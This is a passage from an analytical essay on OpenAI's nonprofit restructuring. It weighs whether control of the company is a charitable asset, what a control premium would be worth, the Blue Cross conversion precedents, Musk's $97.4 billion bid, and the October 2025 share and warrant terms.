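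According to Jones, the main danger is that the charity's managers may also be the buyers, who want to pay as little as possible. The charity must therefore receive at least fair market value, and anyone with an interest in the buyer must stay off the charity's side of the negotiation. The process must also be sound, even if the price is good. Jones cites *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, in which the Delaware Supreme Court found that the directors had breached their duties even though shareholders received a premium for their stock. Managers who mishandle a charity's sale may personally owe substantial federal taxes on it.

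Jones thought OpenAI could meet these requirements. Most of its directors were outsiders who would have no financial interest in the buyer, and the board had hired valuation experts. Altman, who reportedly would receive equity, could take part only on the buyer's side. Jones concluded that these steps made the deal much more likely to go through without undue trouble under tax or state law.

Of the independent scholars who have written about OpenAI, Jones comes closest to treating fair value as sufficient. But his article appeared seven weeks before OpenAI published its plan, and it does not discuss nonprofit control or the purpose clause. It also rests on a view of charity that the plan's critics reject. Jones regards the taxpayers who subsidised a charity's assets as the real owners, and holds that a fair price and process protect their financial interest. Even a full price does not protect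 the non-financial interest in how AGI turns out.

Few other scholars have taken this side. The professors who have defended OpenAI most prominently did so as its expert witnesses in Musk's lawsuit. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists Daniel Hemel of New York University, John Coates of Harvard, and Peter Frumkin, a specialist in philanthropy at Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania. OpenAI chose them partly to answer Musk's expert, David Schizer of Columbia, who testified that OpenAI's governance departed from nonprofit custom.

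Hemel told the jury in May 2026 that he had examined the 100 largest American charities and found that 92% had for-profit subsidiaries. Most had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit has over its own, he testified, according to Local News Matters. His example was the trust that runs a school for underprivileged children in Pennsylvania and owns the Hershey chocolate company, worth about $30 billion. Coates disputed Schizer's claim that OpenAI's nonprofit had received unfair terms in its dealings with its subsidiary and Microsoft.

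Neither was defending a sale of control, which OpenAI had stopped proposing a year earlier. Still, Hemel's survey suggests that it isn't unusual for a charity to keep its distance from a large business. How much this helps the case for cash or shares depends on how the business relates to the charity's purpose. The Hershey trust uses chocolate profits to run its school, and it could run the school equally well on income from government bonds. OpenAI's company, by contrast, develops the technology that the nonprofit's purpose concerns.

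### OpenAI's letter of May 2025

The California coalition's petition of 9 April 2025 accused OpenAI of failing to protect the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI gave its fullest account of those assets in its lawyers' reply to the state's attorney general on 15 May, ten days after the company announced that it had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argued that even if a charitable trust covered everything the nonprofit owned, its charitable assets "consist principally of its equity interests" in the company, and that nobody had diverted those interests to private use. The nonprofit had transferred other assets to the company in 2019, but in return it had received a capped stake of equal value, according to an independent valuation, and a claim on the profits above investors' caps.

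A defender of the 2024 plan could use that description to argue that, if the nonprofit's assets are mainly shares of one kind, it could exchange them for shares of another kind and lose nothing, provided the valuation was right. The lawyers did not draw this conclusion. Their use of "principally" also left room for other assets, and they did not say whether control might be one of them.

They had no need to, because they denied that the nonprofit was selling anything, calling the revised plan "not a sale or a conversion, or anything of the kind". The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* reports that Altman had written to employees that month: "This is not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler."

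OpenAI's lawyers relied heavily on the nonprofit's continuing control. They promised that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, that it could remove them at any time for any reason, and that the company would need its consent to change the mission or sell itself. They rejected the coalition's request for a new valuation because, they said, it assumed a change of control that would not happen. They also dismissed comparisons with health charities that had become businesses, saying that OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting into one.

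The letter's model of a charity with a commercial arm was the Mozilla Foundation, which kept control of the company that makes the Firefox browser. The letter is therefore evidence of how OpenAI valued the nonprofit's holdings, but not a defense of exchanging control for money.

It is also unfair to the petitioners. The lawyers wrote that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. Obsolete, which obtained and published the letter, points out that when the coalition wrote its petition in April, everyone understood that OpenAI planned to do this.

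### Control of a company that falls behind

The best argument for an exchange is that control matters but might lose its value. Control of an AI developer serves the nonprofit's purpose only while that developer has some influence over how AGI turns out. If the nonprofit's authority deters investors, the company will fall behind, and the nonprofit will be left controlling a laboratory with little influence over AGI. By then, its control would also sell for little. A board that expected this might serve the mission better by selling early and using the money.

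OpenAI's lawyers supplied figures for the first part of this argument in their May letter. GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years before. In 2025 Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI and Google $75 billion, and Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion. The lawyers warned that without more capital for OpenAI, a few powerful people and companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI. They were defending a PBC under nonprofit control, but OpenAI had given the same need for capital as its reason for the 2024 plan.

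It is less certain that the nonprofit's control hindered raising the money. The lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer them conventional shares. Obsolete says this contradicts Bloomberg's report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. Both statements could be true, since a company can turn away some investors after others have declined. But neither distinguishes investors who disliked the capped returns from those who disliked the nonprofit.

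The conditions investors attached to their money are better evidence. According to Obsolete, these conditions reportedly covered most of the more than $46 billion that OpenAI raised between October 2024 and April 2025, while under nonprofit control. Investors evidently wanted a change badly enough to bargain for it. But OpenAI agreed to those terms, and Not for Private Gain asked whether the nonprofit's board had formally approved them. If the board did, its directors helped create the pressure that OpenAI later cited as a reason for ending their control.

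Events after the reversal test the argument more directly. SoftBank, whose investment depended partly on the restructuring, did not object when OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Its finance chief said "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's point of view. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in April 2025, according to Chan Loui. By the trial in spring 2026, its valuation had reached $852 billion, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, and the nonprofit still appointed the company's directors.

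OpenAI could therefore raise vast sums without ending nonprofit control. This is strong evidence that the 2024 plan was unnecessary, though it does not show that investors would have accepted the old structure indefinitely. The nonprofit's control was narrower after October 2025 than before. Obsolete took SoftBank's calm as a sign that the revised plan had kept the appearance of control but given up much of the substance.

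Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money. TechYes' *John Coates, OpenAI's expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026) paraphrases Coates as saying, about the nonprofit's shrinking stake, that he would prefer 30% of $200 billion to a much larger share of something much smaller. Both are reasonable arguments for taking outside investment, but the nonprofit had been doing that since 2019 without giving up control.

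The critics also deny that falling behind would count as failure. They argue that the nonprofit has a duty to its mission, not to winning the race. Not for Private Gain states that "OpenAI's structure, by design, comes with competitive costs". OpenAI's lawyers blurred this distinction in their May letter. They quoted the mission correctly, as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but then described it as *building* AGI that benefits all of humanity. A laboratory that could not keep up would fail if its purpose were to build AGI, but under the certificate's wording it might still succeed by helping a more careful developer.

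OpenAI could answer, as its Charter says, that a laboratory needs to be near the front to have any influence. In its December 2024 announcement, OpenAI also claimed credit for the "vibrant competition" in AI and said that its pursuit of leadership could inspire others to advance the mission. But if competitors are advancing the mission too, it matters less whether OpenAI stays ahead of them. The claim also fits poorly with the Charter, which treats late-stage competition as a danger because a race might leave no "time for adequate safety precautions".

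Another version of the argument concerns China. In a submission to the White House's science office, OpenAI wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. Not for Private Gain expected OpenAI to use this to justify the restructuring, and replied that OpenAI was not the only American developer at the frontier. It also argued that a profit-driven OpenAI might weaken the American position by selling technology abroad, and pointed to the chip maker Nvidia, which was lobbying for looser limits on its sales to China. The comparison with Nvidia is speculative, but the first reply is good, because a national lead in AI does not depend on who controls one of several American companies.

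The argument from competition is also hard to reconcile with the argument from the certificate. A defender of the exchange cites OpenAI's statements that it need not build AGI itself to show that grants can fulfil the purpose. But the same defender has to treat OpenAI's success in building AGI as nearly indispensable to show that the company must have more capital, even if raising it severely weakens the company's governance.

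Both can be true only if the company keeps serving the mission after the nonprofit gives up control, so that a well-funded laboratory and a well-funded foundation work towards the same end. OpenAI assumed this in December 2024, when it proposed to make its mission the new company's stated public benefit. But the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) may balance that benefit against shareholders' returns, and Obsolete reported in 2025 that legal scholars could not find any case in which a Delaware PBC had been held liable for neglecting its mission.

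## The case for allowing a sale on strict conditions

If the law does little to make a public benefit corporation's directors pursue its mission, a nonprofit that sold control would have to pursue the mission from outside the company. Some of OpenAI's critics thought it could, if the buyer paid for control and the money went to a charity independent of OpenAI. They disagreed about whether OpenAI's own nonprofit could be that charity.

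### Chan Loui and Horwitz's conditions

In a February 2025 Bloomberg Law article, Chan Loui and Horwitz opposed OpenAI's plan but wrote that the nonprofit "need not serve as the parent company" if the deal met certain conditions.

The nonprofit would have to receive fair market value for everything it gave up. That meant compensation for losing control, a share of the enormous value OpenAI expected to create, and enough cash to operate. A majority of its board would need to have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners, a stricter test than OpenAI's own. As part of its new work, the nonprofit would also have to monitor AI companies, including OpenAI, and report on what they did.

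In his interview with Chan Loui the previous November, Wiblin had pointed out that shareholders in a private company often cannot sell for years. A nonprofit that received only shares might have nothing to spend until AGI had already arrived, when money could do little to influence it. Chan Loui suggested a mix of cash and shares, including some voting shares, so that the nonprofit would still have a say in the company.

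Monitoring is the most distinctive condition, because it would keep the nonprofit working on AGI rather than on general philanthropy. But Chan Loui and Horwitz do not mention giving the nonprofit any right to inspect the companies it would monitor. As OpenAI's parent, it can demand to see internal test results, but after a sale it might have to rely on whatever the companies chose to release.

The conditions are also hard to reconcile with Chan Loui's view that the nonprofit's purpose is tied to controlling the company. If monitoring from outside comes close enough to that purpose, control can't be essential to it. The two positions are most consistent if the conditions are what a court should require under *cy pres*, once OpenAI had shown that it needed to change its purpose. Bloomberg Law's description of the nonprofit's new purposes as "approximately like its current ones" supports this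 reading. On this reading, Chan Loui and Horwitz were setting terms for a sale that they did not think OpenAI was entitled to make.

### Sending the money to a different charity

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, did not trust OpenAI's nonprofit with the proceeds of a sale. Its president, Robert Weissman, first wrote to California's attorney general in January 2024. His *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI's Nonprofit Status* argued that the reversal of Altman's dismissal suggested that the company now controlled the nonprofit. California law lets the attorney general ask a court to dissolve a charity that fails to carry out its purposes, and Weissman urged him to investigate whether to do so. If the nonprofit were dissolved, the company's investors would pay for everything it held, and the money would endow one or more foundations for AI ethics and safety.

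Weissman wanted the payment to include an unusually large premium for control, because the buyer would gain the freedom to run the company for profit. That freedom would seem to be worth less if, as he suspected, the company was already being run for profit. But the legal right to control the company can still be worth a great deal to a buyer even if the present board doesn't use it, since a later board might.

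In Public Citizen's *As OpenAI Goes For-Profit*, Weissman put the payment at $30 billion or more and said it must go to an independent charity for AI safety and access. He held to this view when OpenAI promised to keep the nonprofit in control and give it a stake worth $100 billion. Public Citizen's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Should Not Be Allowed to Receive $100B Stake* quotes him predicting that the nonprofit would act as a "corporate foundation" for the company's benefit. He also objected that the arrangement would protect OpenAI's managers from their shareholders, and he considered control by a compliant nonprofit worse than no nonprofit control.

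The California coalition that petitioned the attorney general in April 2025 made similar demands. According to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025), it had about 60 members, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity. They included labour leaders as well as charities and foundations. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) lists what they wanted a lawsuit to achieve:

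- A court would halt the restructuring until the state had dealt with their concerns about the nonprofit's assets, control and purpose.
- OpenAI would account for everything the nonprofit had received, spent, invested and developed.
- The valuation would include the nonprofit's right to control the company, and would come to at least $97.4 billion, the amount that a group led by Musk had bid for the nonprofit's assets that February.
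- All the assets would go to new or existing charities "fully independent of OpenAI" that had the skills and track record to advance its charitable purposes.

Economic Security Project, one of the coalition's supporters, put the charitable assets at "up to $300 billion" in its press release *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025). That was roughly the value of the whole company. Investors and employees also had large claims on that value, so the figure overstates what the nonprofit could have received.

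### Blue Cross of California

Public Citizen and the coalition took their model from health care. In the 1990s, many US nonprofit hospitals and health insurers that had grown with the help of tax exemptions became for-profit businesses. California law required a converting nonprofit to give charity the full value of the company over time. This usually created a foundation that made health grants. The USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy's *Health Philanthropy* counts more than 20 of these foundations in California, with over $7 billion in total. Two of them, The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation, joined the petition against OpenAI.

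Blue Cross of California, the state's largest health insurer, is the precedent Weissman called a blueprint. In 1993 it moved most of its private health business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold 18% of WellPoint to investors for $517 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Agrees to Pay $100 Million to Charity* (1993), the conversion law did not apply, because Blue Cross still owned the rest of WellPoint and so had not fully converted. A state legislator then introduced a bill to force it to pay. Blue Cross headed off the bill in August 1993 by agreeing to give health programmes $100 million, at $5 million a year for 20 years.

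According to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), regulators at first approved the transfer to WellPoint, but the state's Department of Corporations later decided that it had failed to protect the charity's assets. The department's commissioner turned down Blue Cross's offer of $100 million and hired independent consultants to value the company. After negotiations, Blue Cross agreed to hand over all its assets, worth more than $3.2 billion, over 30 times its original offer.

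By then Blue Cross wanted to become a for-profit company itself. Regulators made it dedicate its 80% stake in WellPoint to charity as part of that conversion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996). The deal created The California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, which received cash and shares in the new company.

Nevada's experience suggests why the coalition wanted a valuation first. When Colorado's Blue Cross took over Nevada's in 1996, Nevada's regulators failed to value the insurer before its assets left the state. Governing reports that Nevada got only $1.5 million, for a children's health foundation.

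Even California may have settled for too little. Chan Loui told Wiblin that Horwitz, who has studied these conversions, thinks a couple of the large foundations should have received much more. In 1995 Blue Cross's directors turned down a $4.8 billion offer for WellPoint from a rival, Blue Shield, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants’ Deal Off*. Blue Cross's 80% share would have been about $3.8 billion, some $600 million more than the foundations got. The comparison is rough, because the foundations also held shares that could rise in value.

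The model also fits a health insurer better than it fits OpenAI. A foundation that pays for poor people's medical care does something close to what a charitable insurer did, so money can replace much of what the public lost. Grants are a much poorer substitute for control of an AGI developer. Even in health care, the money might meet little of the need. Sullivan reports in *Foundation* that the heads of the two Blue Cross foundations considered their $3 billion barely a drop in the bucket.

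Regulators did not approve every health conversion that offered to pay. Gray (2003) notes that Maryland and Kansas rejected theirs. A case from Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, comes closest to what Chan Loui and Horwitz proposed. In 1996 Delaware's Blue Cross planned to sell its business to New Jersey's, keep $103 million, and become a centre that published comparisons of health plans and services. Community Catalyst reports that Delaware's insurance department put the deal on hold. The department worried that the price was too low and had doubts about what the proceeds would fund. The two insurers dropped the deal the following April.

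### OpenAI's reply about the health statute

In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers denied that any conversion was planned and argued in a footnote that the health cases had relied on statutes that did not apply to OpenAI. They cited section 5914 of California's Corporations Code, which covers nonprofits that operate or control a health facility.

They were right that section 5914 does not cover an AI laboratory. But Blue Cross was an insurer, and the Department of Corporations handled its conversion, so a law about health facilities does not explain the main precedent. The petitioners did not rely on section 5914 either. They based their case on the attorney general's authority over charitable assets in general, and used the health conversions to show what he could achieve.

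A Connecticut case provides some evidence that a state can use charity law in this way. In 1997 a lawyer acting as the state's special attorney general sued the insurer Anthem, which had merged with Connecticut's Blue Cross. He alleged that the assets were subject to a charitable trust and that both companies had breached their fiduciary duties. In 1999 Anthem agreed to put about $41 million into a foundation to settle the case. The settlement does not show that he would have won.

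The lawyers' other point, that there was no conversion, resembles Blue Cross's position in 1993. Blue Cross had also kept control of its subsidiary, with 82% of the shares, but the state still intervened. The health regulators had an advantage, though, because Blue Cross needed the Department of Corporations to approve its conversion. That put the commissioner in a strong position to refuse $100 million. No agency had comparable power to license AI developers, so OpenAI's critics depended on how hard two attorneys general were willing to push.

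### Whether naming a price concedes the sale

The coalition asked for a valuation of control, which made it harder to argue that no amount of money could replace that control. The San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up* quotes its leader, Fred Blackwell, telling Politico that the petition "isn't about trying to stop the conversion". Yet he and the other petitioners had written that ending nonprofit control would cause "irreparable harm". A regulator who heard both statements might reasonably conclude that a payment of $97.4 billion would make up for the harm.

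Still, people can put a figure on a loss without agreeing to sell. Courts award damages for a lost limb even though limbs are not for sale. The coalition believed that OpenAI had already misused the charity's assets, so it saw a valuation partly as a way to measure that harm. The comparison with damages is weaker for a board negotiating a sale, because the board can still refuse.

Wiblin dealt with this by separating the most that any buyer would pay for control from the least that the nonprofit could accept and still pursue its mission as well as before. If the best offer fell short of that minimum, he said, the nonprofit should keep control. A critic can therefore insist on a full valuation, so that nobody takes control for nothing, and still believe that no offer would be high enough. The practical danger is that negotiations are likely to settle on what a buyer would pay, because bankers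 know how to estimate that figure and there is no agreed method for working out what the nonprofit would need.

### An independent foundation or a conflicted parent

A parent whose board overlaps with the company's has great legal power but little incentive to use it against the company. An independent foundation would have less power but more freedom to criticise OpenAI in public. Chan Loui suggested that it could even fund another developer, such as the company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, if that company seemed more likely to build AGI safely.

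That freedom would depend partly on how the buyer paid. Chan Loui and Horwitz wanted the nonprofit to monitor OpenAI and share in its future value. A monitor whose endowment consisted of OpenAI shares would lose money whenever its reports damaged the company. The Blue Cross foundations also held shares in the business they came from, but their job was to make health grants, not to monitor WellPoint. Cash would avoid the conflict, though Chan Loui doubted that OpenAI had enough.

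OpenAI responded to doubts about its nonprofit by appointing a commission of outsiders to advise on its charitable work. One member, Robert Ross, had led The California Endowment, and the convener, Daniel Zingale, had been a senior vice president there. The endowment was one of the foundations that the coalition held up as a model. But an advisory commission did not make the nonprofit's board any more independent.

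Making the charity more independent would not necessarily require a sale. An attorney general with enough power to move the nonprofit's assets elsewhere might instead get independent directors onto its board, which would keep control with a charity. The attorney general could also try to transfer control itself to a new charity. The petition is compatible with this, since the coalition counted the right to control among the nonprofit's assets and wanted all of them moved.

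The best argument for leaving the company anyway is what happened in November 2023. The directors who dismissed Altman had legal control, and the coalition itself called them "mission-oriented". They gave way within days, after employees threatened to resign en masse and Microsoft offered to hire them. New directors, however independent, could face the same threat. A foundation with its own cash would not depend on OpenAI's staff or investors in that way, but it could not dismiss the company's chief executive.

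## Whether control is a charitable asset and what it would cost

OpenAI and its critics disagreed about the price of the nonprofit's interest partly because they disagreed about what the nonprofit owned. OpenAI counted the financial stake. The board's chairman, Bret Taylor, had promised full value for it, and the company's lawyers treated it as the main charitable asset in their May 2025 letter. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at the investment firm Hangar Management, gave this view some support in Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* She said the law does not require a buyer to pay for control separately from the nonprofit's share of the company's value, but she still thought the nonprofit should benefit from the change.

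Chan Loui and Horwitz disagree with her and count control as an additional asset with its own price. Chan Loui told Wiblin in November 2024 that, as she understood it, the nonprofit's own lawyers also thought it should receive a premium for control. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, also demanded that the charity be fairly compensated for "control over the most transformative technology of our time", according to Law360's *Elon Musk-Led Group Makes $97.4B OpenAI Takeover Bid*.

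Others object to putting any price on control. In a December 2024 brief in Musk's lawsuit, the advocacy group Encode called control over AGI development a "priceless" charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell for any sum, according to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*. Although Encode calls control an asset, it argues, as Not for Private Gain does, that control is how the nonprofit carries out its purpose.

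The directors' duties depend on which of these positions is right. If the nonprofit owns only a financial stake, its directors can let control lapse for nothing, provided they get an accurate price for the stake. If control is also an asset, the directors may sell it at full price, but letting it lapse for nothing would give charitable property to the company's other investors. And if control matters as a means to the charitable purpose, the directors need both full price and good reason to think the purpose would be better served without control.

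Control can be both an asset and a means to a charity's purpose. A lifeboat charity owns boats that an appraiser can value, but it keeps them to rescue people. If it sold them all at full price, it would lose no money but could no longer reach anyone at sea. So people who call control priceless can accept that it is property, as long as they deny that a fair price settles whether the charity may sell it.

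Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, seems to have agreed. Obsolete lists the questions she set out in her own brief that December: whether a restructuring would lose or impair the charitable purpose of the assets, whether any for-profit company would keep to that purpose, whether the directors were doing their duty, and whether the deal met Delaware's "entire fairness" test. Only the question about that test, which covers both price and process, is directly about money.

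### What buyers pay for control

An ordinary share carries a claim on profits and, usually, a vote. A small shareholder's vote rarely changes anything, so the everyday market price mostly reflects the profits. Someone who buys enough votes to choose the directors can replace the managers, change the strategy or sell the company, and will pay more per share for that power. Analysts usually measure this extra amount, called the control premium, by comparing a takeover offer with the share price before news of the offer got out. Obsolete puts the premium typically at 20% to 30% and occasionally as high as 70%. Wiblin and Chan Loui mention 20% to 40%.

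An example with invented numbers shows what a charity could lose. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion at the price of its ordinary shares, and a charity owns 30% of those shares and has the right to choose the board.

- Without control, the charity's shares are worth $30 billion.
- A premium of 30% on those shares adds $9 billion, so the stake with control is worth $39 billion.
- If a buyer pays $30 billion and gets control as well, the charity loses $9 billion, or almost a quarter of what it should have received.

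The buyer keeps that $9 billion. An appraiser who valued only the shares would report that the charity had received full value.

The 2024 plan was a little different because the nonprofit would have given up control and held shares afterwards. Suppose the charity in the example does this, and the company becomes worth 30% more because investors no longer worry about the charity's decisions. The charity's shares rise by $9 billion. The other shareholders' shares rise by $21 billion, and they have paid nothing for the increase. A charity that bargained well would ask for some of that $21 billion.

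The estimated value of control depends more on what the percentage is applied to than on the percentage itself. Obsolete estimated in February 2025 that the nonprofit's control could be worth $60 billion to $210 billion, or 20% to 70% of the $300 billion at which investors were reportedly about to value the whole company. Chan Loui assumed that the percentage applied to the value of the shares being sold. For the stake of about $30 billion then under discussion, the same percentages give $6 billion to $21 billion.

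Obsolete's method is closer to what the 2024 plan would have done, because all the investors stood to gain from the plan. But its range is probably too high, because takeover premiums also reflect the savings buyers expect from merging two businesses, and removing a nonprofit's board would not produce any.

Wiblin suggested another way to find the price, by imagining an auction in which Microsoft, Google and the world's governments could all bid for control of OpenAI. Chan Loui pointed out that after the restructuring, there might be no single owner with more than half the votes. In that case nobody would have bought control, and the plan would have ended the nonprofit's control and left the votes spread among many shareholders.

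Investors plainly wanted the nonprofit's control gone. According to Transformer, they could reclaim $6.6 billion with 9% interest if OpenAI did not restructure. OpenAI could have argued that no premium was due because no buyer had received anything, but the investors' demand for the change would have made that argument weak.

### What a market price leaves out

Even a fair premium would measure the wrong thing for the nonprofit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the nonprofit uses its control to delay new products for safety testing, which costs the company $1 billion a year in profit. A buyer who intends to skip the testing will add the value of those profits to its offer.

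The buyer will offer roughly the same amount whether the testing prevents a disaster or does nothing, since most of the people a disaster would harm are not shareholders. The offer would fall only if the buyer expected courts to make the company pay for the harm. The charity therefore can't tell from the offer how much it would give up by selling.

Michael Dorff, a corporate-law scholar at UCLA, doubted that anyone could put even a financial value on control of AGI. He told Obsolete in October 2024 that if AGI were five years away, people would by then be either living in leisure or dead, and control might be worth "almost infinite amounts of money".

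Encode goes further in its brief, citing OpenAI's claims that AGI will be "built exactly once" and could change society so much that "money itself ceases to have value". If so, cash would be worth least to the nonprofit in the future it was founded to prepare for. This is a fair point against a company that makes such claims, but it relies on OpenAI's most extreme forecast.

### The published figures

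Between January and December 2025, several figures appeared for what the nonprofit owned or might receive.

| Date | Figure | What it covered | Whether it priced control |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About $30 billion | Shares the nonprofit might receive under the 2024 plan | No separate amount reported |
| February 2025 | $97.4 billion | All the nonprofit's assets, in a bid led by Musk | Included control, but gave it no separate price |
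| October 2025 | About $130 billion | 26% of the PBC's ordinary shares | No |
| October 2025 | Undisclosed | A warrant, or right to receive more shares later | No |
| 31 December 2025 | About $167 billion | Ordinary shares and rights to more shares | No |

The January figure came from the *Financial Times*, which said the parties had not settled the final price. The previous October, The Information had reported that the nonprofit would get at least 25% of the new company, a stake then worth $37.5 billion. Chan Loui had heard estimates as high as $80 billion, about half of the company's valuation at the time. Not for Private Gain calculates that $30 billion was 19% of the company at its October 2024 valuation and 9% at the much higher valuation it was seeking by January.

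Musk's bid came closest to putting a price on control. Toberoff (2025) wrote to the nonprofit's board on 10 February on behalf of Musk's company xAI and a group of investment firms, which expected to pay $97.375 billion in cash for "all assets" of the nonprofit. The bidders based this price on the assumption that OpenAI had told the truth about the nonprofit's "ownership and complete control" of its for-profit companies. The price therefore covered control, the profits above investors' caps, and anything else the nonprofit owned, and the letter does not give a separate figure for each.

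The $97.4 billion bid and the $30 billion stake were for different assets, so the $67.4 billion difference between them is not the price of control. The $30 billion was for shares in a reorganised company with no profit caps, whereas Musk's group would have bought the nonprofit's existing rights. xAI might also have paid extra to take over OpenAI because the two were competitors.

The offer was also conditional on an inspection of OpenAI's books and a further agreement. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, and The Independent (2025) reports that his lawyer said Musk would withdraw the bid if OpenAI abandoned its plan to become a for-profit company. In 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, recorded the day after the bid, Chan Loui said most people saw it as a tactic to make OpenAI pay the nonprofit more. She also thought $97.4 billion might be a reasonable price if the whole company was worth $156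 billion, but perhaps not at the $260 billion SoftBank was then considering.

The board unanimously turned the bid down on 14 February. Metz (2025) quotes Taylor as saying that "OpenAI is not for sale". Fortune (2025) points out that a charity's board has no duty to accept the highest bid. But a sale would still have to be at fair market value, and Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit-law scholar, said in *Elon Musk Leads $97.4 Billion Bid to Control OpenAI* (2025) that the bid appeared to set that value very high. If the board had turned down $97.4 billion from Musk and then accepted $30 billion in shares from OpenAI, it would have had to explain the difference.

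OpenAI's lawyer explained the refusal in a letter to Toberoff, saying the offer was "not in the best interests of OAI's mission". This was a good reason. Chan Loui had said the board could weigh the effect on the charitable purpose as well as the money, for example by asking whom Musk would put on the nonprofit's board. But the reason assumes that the mission can outweigh a very large sum of money, as critics of the 2024 plan had been saying. The board could hardly apply that test to Musk's offer without also applying it to OpenAI's own.

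In October 2025, the nonprofit's shares were valued at the same rate as Microsoft's, with no premium for control. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the nonprofit's 26% stake was worth $130 billion and Microsoft's 27% was worth $135 billion, or $5 billion per percentage point in each case. The lack of a premium is to be expected, since the nonprofit kept the right to appoint directors through its Class N stock. But it gave up the power to manage the company directly, and none of the published figures includes a payment for that.

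The latest figures come from the nonprofit's tax filing for 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the nonprofit began that year with about $14 million on hand. By year's end, it held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) notes that these two amounts make up the full $167 billion. The total therefore seems to include nothing for the power to appoint the company's directors.

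### The profits above the caps

The nonprofit also gave up a financial claim in October 2025, so even someone who thinks equity is its only asset can object to the terms. Under the old structure, it had a direct stake of about 2%, according to a 2023 report that Not for Private Gain cites, and a right to all profits above investors' caps. It exchanged these for 26% of the shares and the warrant.

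Whether that was a good exchange depends on how much profit the company eventually makes and on where the caps were. Wiblin had heard estimates that investors and staff would take anything from the first $200 billion to the first $1 trillion. Let P be the company's total profits in today's money, and let T be the point at which everyone else has reached their cap. The old claim paid P − T if profits passed T, and nothing if they didn't. A 26% shareholding is worth 0.26P. (This leaves out the 2% stake, the warrant and any new shares the company issues, and treats all the investors as reaching their caps together.)

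The shares and the old claim are worth the same when P is T divided by 0.74. If T was $1 trillion, the nonprofit is better off with the shares unless profits exceed about $1.35 trillion. If T was only $200 billion, that threshold drops to about $270 billion. OpenAI has not published the details of the caps, so outsiders can't tell which value of T is closer to the truth.

Even someone who knew the caps would have to guess how likely enormous profits are. Wiblin gave the example of a company with a 99% chance of earning nothing and a 1% chance of earning $100 trillion. The nonprofit would almost certainly receive nothing, but its claim would still be worth about $1 trillion on average. If the chance were one in a thousand, the claim would be worth about $100 billion. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to say which figure is right.

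Investors seemed to think the caps might matter. Chan Loui observed that if they had been content with a hundredfold return, they would not have argued about removing the limit.

The blogger thezvi estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion in the exchange, and plausibly more than $500 billion. The estimate is based on the belief that the nonprofit had held most of the company's future profits, and thezvi leaves the full calculation to others. The estimate also assumes that the new control rights are as strong as the old ones, so it does not put a price on control either.

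Not for Private Gain proposes a more careful test: comparing the nonprofit's new shares and warrant with the expected value of its old claim, using the financial projections that OpenAI gave its investors. The group thinks it unlikely that the nonprofit received as much as it gave up, but it has not seen those projections, the details of the caps or the full terms of the warrant.

The warrant gives back some of what the nonprofit would have received if OpenAI became enormously profitable. It entitles the nonprofit to more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Since 26% of the shares was worth $130 billion, the company was worth about $500 billion and would have to reach roughly $5 trillion for the warrant to pay out. OpenAI has called the extra shares "significant additional equity" but has not said how many there are. The $26.8 billion of share rights in the tax filing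 is probably an estimate of the warrant's value, though neither news report says so.

Not for Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order a delay for safety, but a long delay could push the tenfold rise past the deadline and leave the nonprofit without any of the extra shares. The directors must still put the mission first when they decide whether to order one.

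### Selling the shares and keeping control

Since October 2025, the nonprofit has held its power over the company in Class N stock and most of its financial interest in ordinary shares. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, 2026) explains that the Class N stock is separate from the nonprofit's 26% of ordinary shares. The nonprofit could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board, or give up the Class N stock and keep the ordinary shares.

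The Class N stock is a problem for the view that only equity counts. The nonprofit could surrender that stock for nothing and still show regulators that its $140 billion of ordinary shares was untouched, or had even gained value. On the equity view it would have lost nothing, even though it would have given up the right to choose the directors of one of the world's most valuable companies. The nonprofit also plainly owns its Class N stock, which makes it harder to argue that control was never an asset.

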